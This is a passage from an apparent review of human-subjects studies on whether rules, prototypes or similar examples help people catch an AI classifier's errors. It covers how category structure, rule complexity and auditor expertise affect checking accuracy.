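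With only two data sets, it is hard to say how much of the difference between the wine and mushroom results came from category structure. The mushroom tree was slightly smaller, with two fewer end points, which would also make its rules easier to use, and the wine data had larger values, which made mental arithmetic harder. Any of these differences could matter. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test, so the results apply only to people who could understand the explanations after a short tutorial. Participants predicted outputs but did not judge whether those outputs were right, so the study does not show which format would help them catch errors.

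### How longer rules and new terms slow people down

Categories such as Type IV and Type VI need longer rules than Type I, unless the rule uses a more complex idea such as "an odd number of". In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much both kinds of complexity slow people down. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed a practice test.

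Participants read rules about what to feed aliens or which medicines to give them. A simplified example is "if it is raining and the alien is grumpy, then dairy or vegetables". The aliens were imaginary so that nobody could use prior knowledge. In the task that Lage and colleagues call verification, participants saw a recommendation and decided whether it agreed with the rules, which is narrower than checking whether a classification is right.

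The researchers varied the number of rules, the length of their outcomes, and how often a condition appeared. They also introduced new concepts, each combining several conditions. Some versions gave the concept a name and a separate definition, while others listed the conditions in full wherever the rules used them. The table shows the estimated change in the time people took to answer correctly, averaged over verification and two prediction tasks.

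| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each outcome | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | +7.9 seconds | +13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |

New concepts had significant effects for both food and medicine, as did naming them. Length had significant effects for only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect. At these rates, going from two lines to ten would add about 8 or 9 seconds, and going from one new concept to five would add about 24 seconds.

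Shortening a long rule by inventing a term for part of it made people slower. They had to find the definition, check its conditions and return to the rule. However, every question was about a different alien, so people had little chance to get used to a term. An auditor who applies the same definition of "private person" to hundreds of posts may eventually save time by having a name for it.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they suggest this is why people took longer instead of making more mistakes. An auditor with a fixed number of seconds per case might make more mistakes.

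Participants also rated longer rules as harder to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues found that people sometimes consider longer rules more plausible, but they distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility, which they measure by how accurately people apply a model to new cases. The two findings are compatible because a long rule can be tedious to apply and still sound convincing, perhaps because it seems thorough.

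### Leaving out irrelevant details

Leaving out details that don't affect the answer can also make an explanation simpler. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of doing this with 99 people. *Removal* drops a condition that makes no difference among the cases being considered. *Clustering* combines values that lead to the same result, such as "water" and "mud" for the habitat of a flower that needs water.

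Participants learned about invented properties of flowers, mushrooms and cacti, such as whether a flower has a scent. For each kind, they saw two category members with an explanation of why they belonged. They then classified six new cases without explanations. One group had seen full explanations, and the others had seen versions modified by removal, clustering or both.

People who saw clustered explanations were significantly more accurate than those who saw full ones, whether or not the researchers had also removed details. Removing details alone did not significantly improve accuracy. People who saw clustered explanations with details removed answered faster than those who saw full explanations or ones that were only clustered. The evidence for better accuracy is fairly weak, because the overall difference between the groups only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049) and one group had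 only 15 people. None of the changes significantly affected confidence.

Removing a condition that made no difference in past cases can also be risky, because an auditor may need it to check an unusual one. In one of the researchers' examples, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. All the flowers in their set have spiky leaves, so dropping that condition changes no answers. But if a smooth-leaved flower arrives later, the shorter rule can wrongly classify it as scented. Ignoring size in Type II doesn't carry this risk, because size never matters there.

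Across all groups, people were right about 82% of the new cases that belonged to the category and 70% of those that did not. The explained examples were all scented flowers, so people had not seen what disqualifies a flower. A similar problem arises when people see only similar cases that support the AI's answer. The rules themselves may also explain part of the difference here, because people had to confirm several conditions to accept a case but needed only one failed condition to reject it.

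### When a stated rule does not help

Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, tested whether the value of a rule depends on category structure. They had 58 students sort disks with stripes that varied in thickness and tilt. Half of the design used a simple rule that put a disk in category A if its stripes were thick and tilted. In the other half, a disk belonged to A if its stripes were "more thick than tilted", which makes A an information-integration category, like the one that compared a line's length with its tilt.

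Some students learned the rule before they began and saw a reminder after every mistake. The rest found out only whether each answer was right. All classified 600 disks, and the table shows their accuracy on the last 50.

| Category | Students told the rule | Students not told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thick and tilted | 82% | 65% |
| More thick than tilted | 80% | 80% |

The stated rule raised accuracy by 17 points in the first category and made no difference in the second. The students' answers also suggest that they used the rule when they could. Over the last 100 disks of the first category, 13 of the 14 students who knew the rule gave answers that best fitted a rule combining two conditions, compared with 3 of the 13 who did not.

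COVIS predicts this result because it assigns the two kinds of category to separate learning systems. But a person with a single learning system could also fail to benefit from "more thick than tilted", because the instruction doesn't explain how much thickness equals how much tilt. The same rule might have been useful if people had been given a ruler and a formula.

The pandemic ended the experiment early, with 58 students instead of the planned 104. The smaller sample matters little for the first category, where the effect was very large. For the second, a benefit or harm of about 7 percentage points is still possible. We also can't tell from the table which category is easier to learn without a rule, because the gap between A and B was wider in the second category.

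Everyone in this experiment saw hundreds of labelled disks, so it tested what a rule adds to examples. The results suggest that a rule adds a lot for categories where people can apply it, and little or nothing where they can't. However, the students were learning to classify disks themselves and had no AI answers to check. The researchers also didn't compare the rule with a display of prototypes or similar disks.

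The structure of a category can also affect how finely people need to divide it. In an experiment in *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*, some people learned to classify photographs of rocks into broad categories only, while others also learned the subtypes within them. Learning only the broad categories worked better when the rocks in each category looked alike, but learning the subtypes too worked better when the rocks were very different.

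This resembles Type II, in which one average prototype per category is useless but two real examples work well. For a varied category such as poisonous mushrooms, a program might do better to show a typical death cap and a typical fly agaric than a single "typical poisonous mushroom". The rock experiment makes this plausible, but it tested ways of training people, not explanations of a classifier.

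### What remains untested

No published experiment appears to have given auditors rules, prototypes and exemplars for categories with different structures and counted the errors they caught. Comparing separate experiments can't fill this gap, because researchers have mostly tested rules on tables of data and prototypes on photographs. A difference between two studies could therefore come from the explanation format, the category structure or the kind of data. Linja's strong results for rules have a similar weakness, because she chose test digits that fitted the rules.

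Several predictions from the eight objects are therefore still unresolved. In a family-resemblance category, prototypes should help most with members that have only some of the typical features, since the cases most similar to those members may belong to another category. When many features are irrelevant, similar cases should help more if the program ignores those features or shows the auditor which ones matter. The marked patches in the bird experiments may have helped by showing people which features mattered, but the researchers did not vary the categories' structure to test this.

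Rosedahl and colleagues' experiment supports the prediction that a stated rule adds little for information-integration categories. It does not show that a few labelled cases on either side of the boundary would help an auditor more than the rule would.

A classifier's errors can have a different structure from the category. Poisonous mushrooms are too varied for a short rule, but if a classifier fails only on those with cut stems, one condition describes all its errors. In other cases, the errors need the longer rule. The classifier that looked only at colour made two errors on the Type IV objects, 100 and 011, which differ in every feature. Its own rule had one condition, but a rule for its errors would need two combinations of three conditions each. An auditor might therefore need one format to learn about the category and another to learn where the classifier goes wrong.

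## Does the best format depend on the auditor's expertise?

An auditor who knows the subject well may need an explanation only to learn how the classifier fails, while one who knows neither the subject nor the classifier has to learn about both. Several studies have compared how people judge an AI's answers in familiar and unfamiliar subjects. None of them tested rules or compared exemplars with prototypes, so they provide little evidence about which of the three formats suits which auditors.

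### Three kinds of expertise

An auditor can have three kinds of expertise. *Domain expertise* is knowledge of the subject, such as a mycologist's knowledge of mushrooms. The second kind is knowledge of a particular classifier, gained from seeing many of its decisions. The third is knowledge of machine learning in general, such as knowing that a neural network may rely on snow to recognise wolves. Each kind helps in a different way with the poisonous mushroom whose cup stayed in the ground.

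| What the auditor knows | What she can do | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | See the cut stem and doubt the answer "edible" | That the classifier makes the same mistake on other cut mushrooms |
| This classifier | Expect a mistake whenever the stem is cut | A kind of error she hasn't seen before |
| Machine learning | Suspect that the classifier relies on something irrelevant, and test it | That this mushroom is poisonous |

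Participants in Chen and colleagues' study of incomes and biographies seem to have used the first two kinds of knowledge. They drew on intuitions about the right answer, about which features matter and about the AI's limitations. Most also had experience with machine-learning tools, but feature scores still misled them.

Technical knowledge can make people too confident in an explanation. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) describes an observational study in which data scientists tended to misuse and overtrust tools such as SHAP, which calculates feature scores. The study doesn't show whether they would make the same mistake with rules or similar cases.

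Ahn and colleagues ran two experiments of their own, with 800 and 711 people, and gave some participants a chance to learn how reliable an AI was. Participants estimated how likely two people who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some participants saw feature scores, some were told the outcome after each couple, some got both, and some got neither.

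People who learned the outcomes moved their estimates closer to the AI's. Feature scores had a smaller effect that was not reliable across the two experiments. Neither improved accuracy much. Seeing outcomes can teach an auditor that an AI is usually right, but she also needs to know which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

Expertise is also different from enjoying hard thinking in general, which made no significant difference to accuracy in the loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*.

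### Familiar digits and unfamiliar numerals

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested what happens when people check answers in a subject they don't know. Ninety-six native English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland each judged a neural network's classifications of ordinary handwritten digits and of numerals in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka.

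Before each set, participants saw a central image of every numeral with its name, which gave them a prototype of each category. They then judged 21 classifications, 12 right and nine wrong, each shown with the three most similar training images. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the network was right and how helpful the explanation was. The researchers also timed them and, after each set, asked about trust and satisfaction.

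| Measure | Digits, network right | Kannada, network right | Digits, network wrong | Kannada, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement that the network was right | 4.80 | 4.26 | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Classifications people judged correctly | Almost 100% | 90% | 77% | 43% |
| Average helpfulness of the explanation | 4.77 | 4.37 | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Average time | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

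People caught far fewer errors in Kannada digits than in familiar ones, although they spent just as long on the Kannada errors. The percentages in the second row probably overstate slightly how well people did. Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the answer and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejecting it, and their totals suggest that they left out the undecided ratings of 3.

The network was right on about 96% of ordinary images in both scripts, so it would misclassify about 40 out of 1,000. At the rates in the table, people would catch 31 of those errors in digits and reject about three right answers. In Kannada, they would catch 17 errors and reject 96 right answers. An auditor who doesn't know the script would therefore make the final labels worse if she overruled the network whenever she disagreed with it, even if she corrected every error she caught.

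Ford and Keane conclude that similar examples help people recognise right answers in an unfamiliar subject but do not help them catch errors. Their experiment can't establish either claim, because every participant saw examples. An earlier study by Kenny and colleagues did include people without examples, but it used only familiar digits. Ford and Keane do show that three similar images and a prototype of each numeral were not enough to make people as good at checking Kannada as at checking digits.

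Some of the difficulty may come from the numerals themselves rather than from a lack of expertise. Ford and Keane matched the two sets for how closely each image resembled the central image of its category, but some Kannada numerals may still be easy to confuse with one another. If so, people who read Kannada would also miss many of the errors. Testing Kannada readers on the same images would show whether they do.

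Participants gave few signs of knowing how badly they were doing. Their trust in and satisfaction with the system did not differ significantly between the two scripts. They also rated the examples as fairly helpful when the network was wrong about Kannada. An organisation therefore can't rely on auditors to report when they don't know a subject well enough to check it.

### Reoffending and forests

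*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared explanations that show similar cases with other formats on two tasks. 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first task.

Each person made 32 predictions, saw the AI's prediction for each case and could then change their own. One group saw no explanation. The others saw the nearest neighbours, counterfactuals, scores for how important each feature was to the AI in general, or scores for how much each feature contributed to the specific prediction. The study didn't test prototypes or rules.

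Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the AI better, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it when it was right but not when it was wrong. On the forest task, many of the formats helped with none of these. On the reoffending task, *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports the best results for scores showing each feature's contribution. Counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the AI at the right times. Ahn and colleagues, summarising what appears to be the same study, say that none of the formats improved this kind of trust on the unfamiliar task, while two of the four improved it slightly on the familiar one.

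A longer version of the study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, adds a third experiment and reports that contribution scores kept their advantage on the familiar subject even when the AI was more complex.

This seems to conflict with the study of incomes and biographies, in which people made better decisions with similar cases than with feature scores. The studies used different tasks and measures, so neither result refutes the other. The similar cases in that study also had the advantage of showing where the AI had been wrong before. Together, the studies give no reason to think that people who know a subject are always better off with exemplars.

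People can feel familiar with a subject without being experts in it. Many people have opinions about who commits crimes, for example, and some of those opinions are false. Someone who wrongly believes that a feature matters may accept a bad prediction because the explanation mentions that feature.

### What a novice can't see

A novice can see that two cases look alike but may not know whether the resemblance matters. Ford and Keane point out that readers of ordinary digits know a handwritten 2 can have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2. These readers also know that a closed loop at the top would suggest an 8. Someone seeing Kannada numerals for the first time doesn't know which differences are only handwriting and which change the numeral.

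The generalized context model, the exemplar theory in which classification depends on weighted similarity, can show how much this matters. Suppose a classifier labels a poisonous mushroom "edible". The mushroom has white gills, a scaly cap, a ring and a cup. The auditor sees two past cases, one edible and one poisonous. The edible one matches the new mushroom except that it has no cup. The poisonous one has a cup, but its cap is different and it has no ring.

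| Auditor | Attention to the cup | Attention to each other feature | Chance of calling the mushroom edible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 25% | 25% | 73% |
| Expert | 70% | 10% | 12% |

The table assumes a sensitivity of 4 for both auditors. The attention shares are invented, and the model describes cases people remember, not ones they see on a screen. The table still shows how the same two exemplars could lead a novice to accept an error and an expert to reject it.

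A program can help novices notice some of what an expert would by marking the features that matter, as the marked patches in the bird experiments may have done. Ford and Keane suggest also showing people who don't know the subject how much a category varies, because a single central image doesn't show how unusual a member can be.

A novice can learn from a rule which features to check, but she may not understand its terms. A rule that mentions a volva, the cup at the base of some mushrooms, is useless to a picker who doesn't know the word. Even if she learns the definition, she may not recognise a volva that is torn or half buried. She also can't tell whether the rule is true. The false rule "If the stem has no cup, then edible" looks as reasonable to her as one a mycologist would accept.

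A rule can be more useful to novices when they are told the reason for it. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns (2022) in which non-experts made investments with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some were also told why a given factor affects the decision. This group made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the AI's advice, and reported less trust in it. The information was about investing, not the AI, so it gave them a basis for disagreeing with the AI.

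### Visual and conceptual descriptions

Explanations in words can describe what something looks like or what kind of thing it is. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied both in *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*. They asked 62 people at a university to explain why photographs deserved labels like "zebra", "lemon" or "sofa", as if to someone who didn't know the categories, such as a very young child.

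The researchers scored how visual the words were and how close in meaning the nouns were to the label. "Black white stripes" is highly visual, while "chair" is close in meaning to "sofa". They also tracked participants' eye movements. People who looked at more of the image wrote more visual explanations, while those who focused on the main object used more words related to the label.

Two computer-vision experts then rated how well each explanation would teach someone with no knowledge of the category. They gave higher ratings to more visual explanations (*r* = 0.50). Separately, 124 people who knew the categories read the explanations without the photographs and guessed the labels. They guessed better from explanations that were less visual and used words closer in meaning to the label.

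This fits the idea that novices need to know what to look for, while people who know a category can use concepts. But the experiment didn't involve teaching anyone, so the advantage of visual explanations for novices is only the opinion of two computer vision experts, who may not know how beginners learn.

The guessing test is also a poor guide to verification, because an auditor already knows which label the classifier chose. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a horse "zebra" and explains that the animal is a striped relative of the horse. Anyone who knows zebras could guess the label from that text, but to catch the error, the auditor has to look at the photograph and notice that there are no stripes. The visual part of the explanation, "striped", lets her do this whether or not she is an expert.

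Participants also used more visual words for natural categories, such as zebras, and words closer to the label for manufactured ones, such as sofas. The best format may therefore depend on the category as well as on what the auditor knows about it.

### What an expert sees, and what she remembers

A mycologist can reject a similar case if only the lighting matches, and can reject the rule "no cup, then edible" because she knows that the cup can stay in the ground when a mushroom is picked. Even a bad explanation can therefore be useful to her, since she may learn from it that the classifier is relying on the wrong thing.

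But experts also classify by resemblance to cases they remember. In *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (1991), Lee Brooks, Geoffrey Norman and Scott Allen had general practitioners and medical residents diagnose skin conditions from photographs. The doctors were more accurate when they had earlier seen a similar-looking case of the same condition than when the earlier case had looked different.

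The similar case helped in that comparison because it had the right diagnosis. A similar case with a different diagnosis could do harm, as when Thibaut and Gelaes's students misclassified animals that closely resembled ones they had seen before. If a program shows a dermatologist three similar cases, all with the diagnosis the AI has chosen, those cases might therefore influence her more than she realises. This is a prediction about auditors and not a finding, because the doctors had no AI to check.

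Experts may also be unable to say how they reach their judgements. Ford and Keane review experiments in which Thompson and Tangen gave fingerprint experts and novices poor images or little time. The experts were still faster and more accurate than the novices, which suggests they didn't depend on analysing the prints feature by feature. A skilled birdwatcher may likewise know at once that a tern is not a Caspian tern without being able to say how heavy its bill would have to be for it to be one.

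Such an expert might find exemplars easier to use than a rule, since she can compare whole cases without naming the difference. If the classifier's rule refers to the bill's depth in millimetres, she has to translate her impression into a measurement before she can disagree. She could also reject a good rule because it doesn't match her own account of how she classifies, which may be wrong. No study here compared how experts check a classifier with exemplars and with rules.

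Expertise in one subject also doesn't carry over well to others. In another experiment that Ford and Keane review, fingerprint experts were better than novices at matching fingerprints but no better at matching upside-down faces. A radiologist who checks an AI's classifications of skin photographs may therefore need more of the help that a novice needs.

Domain expertise can also affect how people learn about a classifier. In a study by Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), which Ford and Keane also describe, domain experts who saw correct classifications first trusted the system more than those who saw errors first. The order made no such difference to novices, but they overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing several errors. Experts might therefore benefit from seeing a representative mix of cases at the start of training, and novices from being told the error rate.

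Explanations can also raise trust without making anyone better at checking the system. Ford and Keane describe a study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2021) in which explanations made domain experts, but not non-experts, trust a decision-support system more. Ford and Keane suggest that experts add their own knowledge to the system's explanations. That knowledge could help an expert find a flaw in an explanation or think of a reason to accept it.

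Herchenbach and colleagues (2022) propose giving experts prototypes along with near hits (unusual cases that still belong to the category) and near misses (cases that fall just outside it). Ford and Keane warn that nobody has tested this combination on users, who may find so many kinds of explanation hard to handle. Near hits and near misses might help novices at least as much as experts, because they show where one category ends and another begins, which people looking at Kannada numerals didn't know.

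### Professionals at work

The doctors and fingerprint experts in these studies worked without an AI, and most of the people who checked an AI's answers were students or crowdworkers. None of these experiments tested whether exemplars, prototypes or rules best help practising clinicians or content reviewers catch a classifier's errors.

Some evidence about what professionals want comes from interviews and workshops on AI for kidney transplants, held over more than nine months and followed by a literature review. The researchers found that experts such as surgeons prefer few or no explanations in easy cases, where a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty are enough. Almost everyone wanted explanations to be available when needed, especially in cases that were hard to predict. Like the birdwatchers' preferences, these findings don't show what would help experts find errors.

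Showing explanations only on request would save surgeons time, but it relies on them to recognise which cases are hard. An AI can be confidently wrong about a case that looks easy, and a surgeon who agrees with it will have no reason to open the explanation. On-request explanations therefore work best for errors that an expert already suspects.

Content reviewers may differ from doctors because an organisation's policy partly defines the category they are judging. A company can decide that posts containing a private person's address must be removed, whereas a mushroom's edibility doesn't depend on anyone's policy. A reviewer's domain expertise therefore includes knowing the policy and, where its terms are unclear, how the organisation has decided similar posts. A new reviewer could look up those decisions, while an experienced one may rely on the ones she remembers, including some made under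 an older version of the policy.
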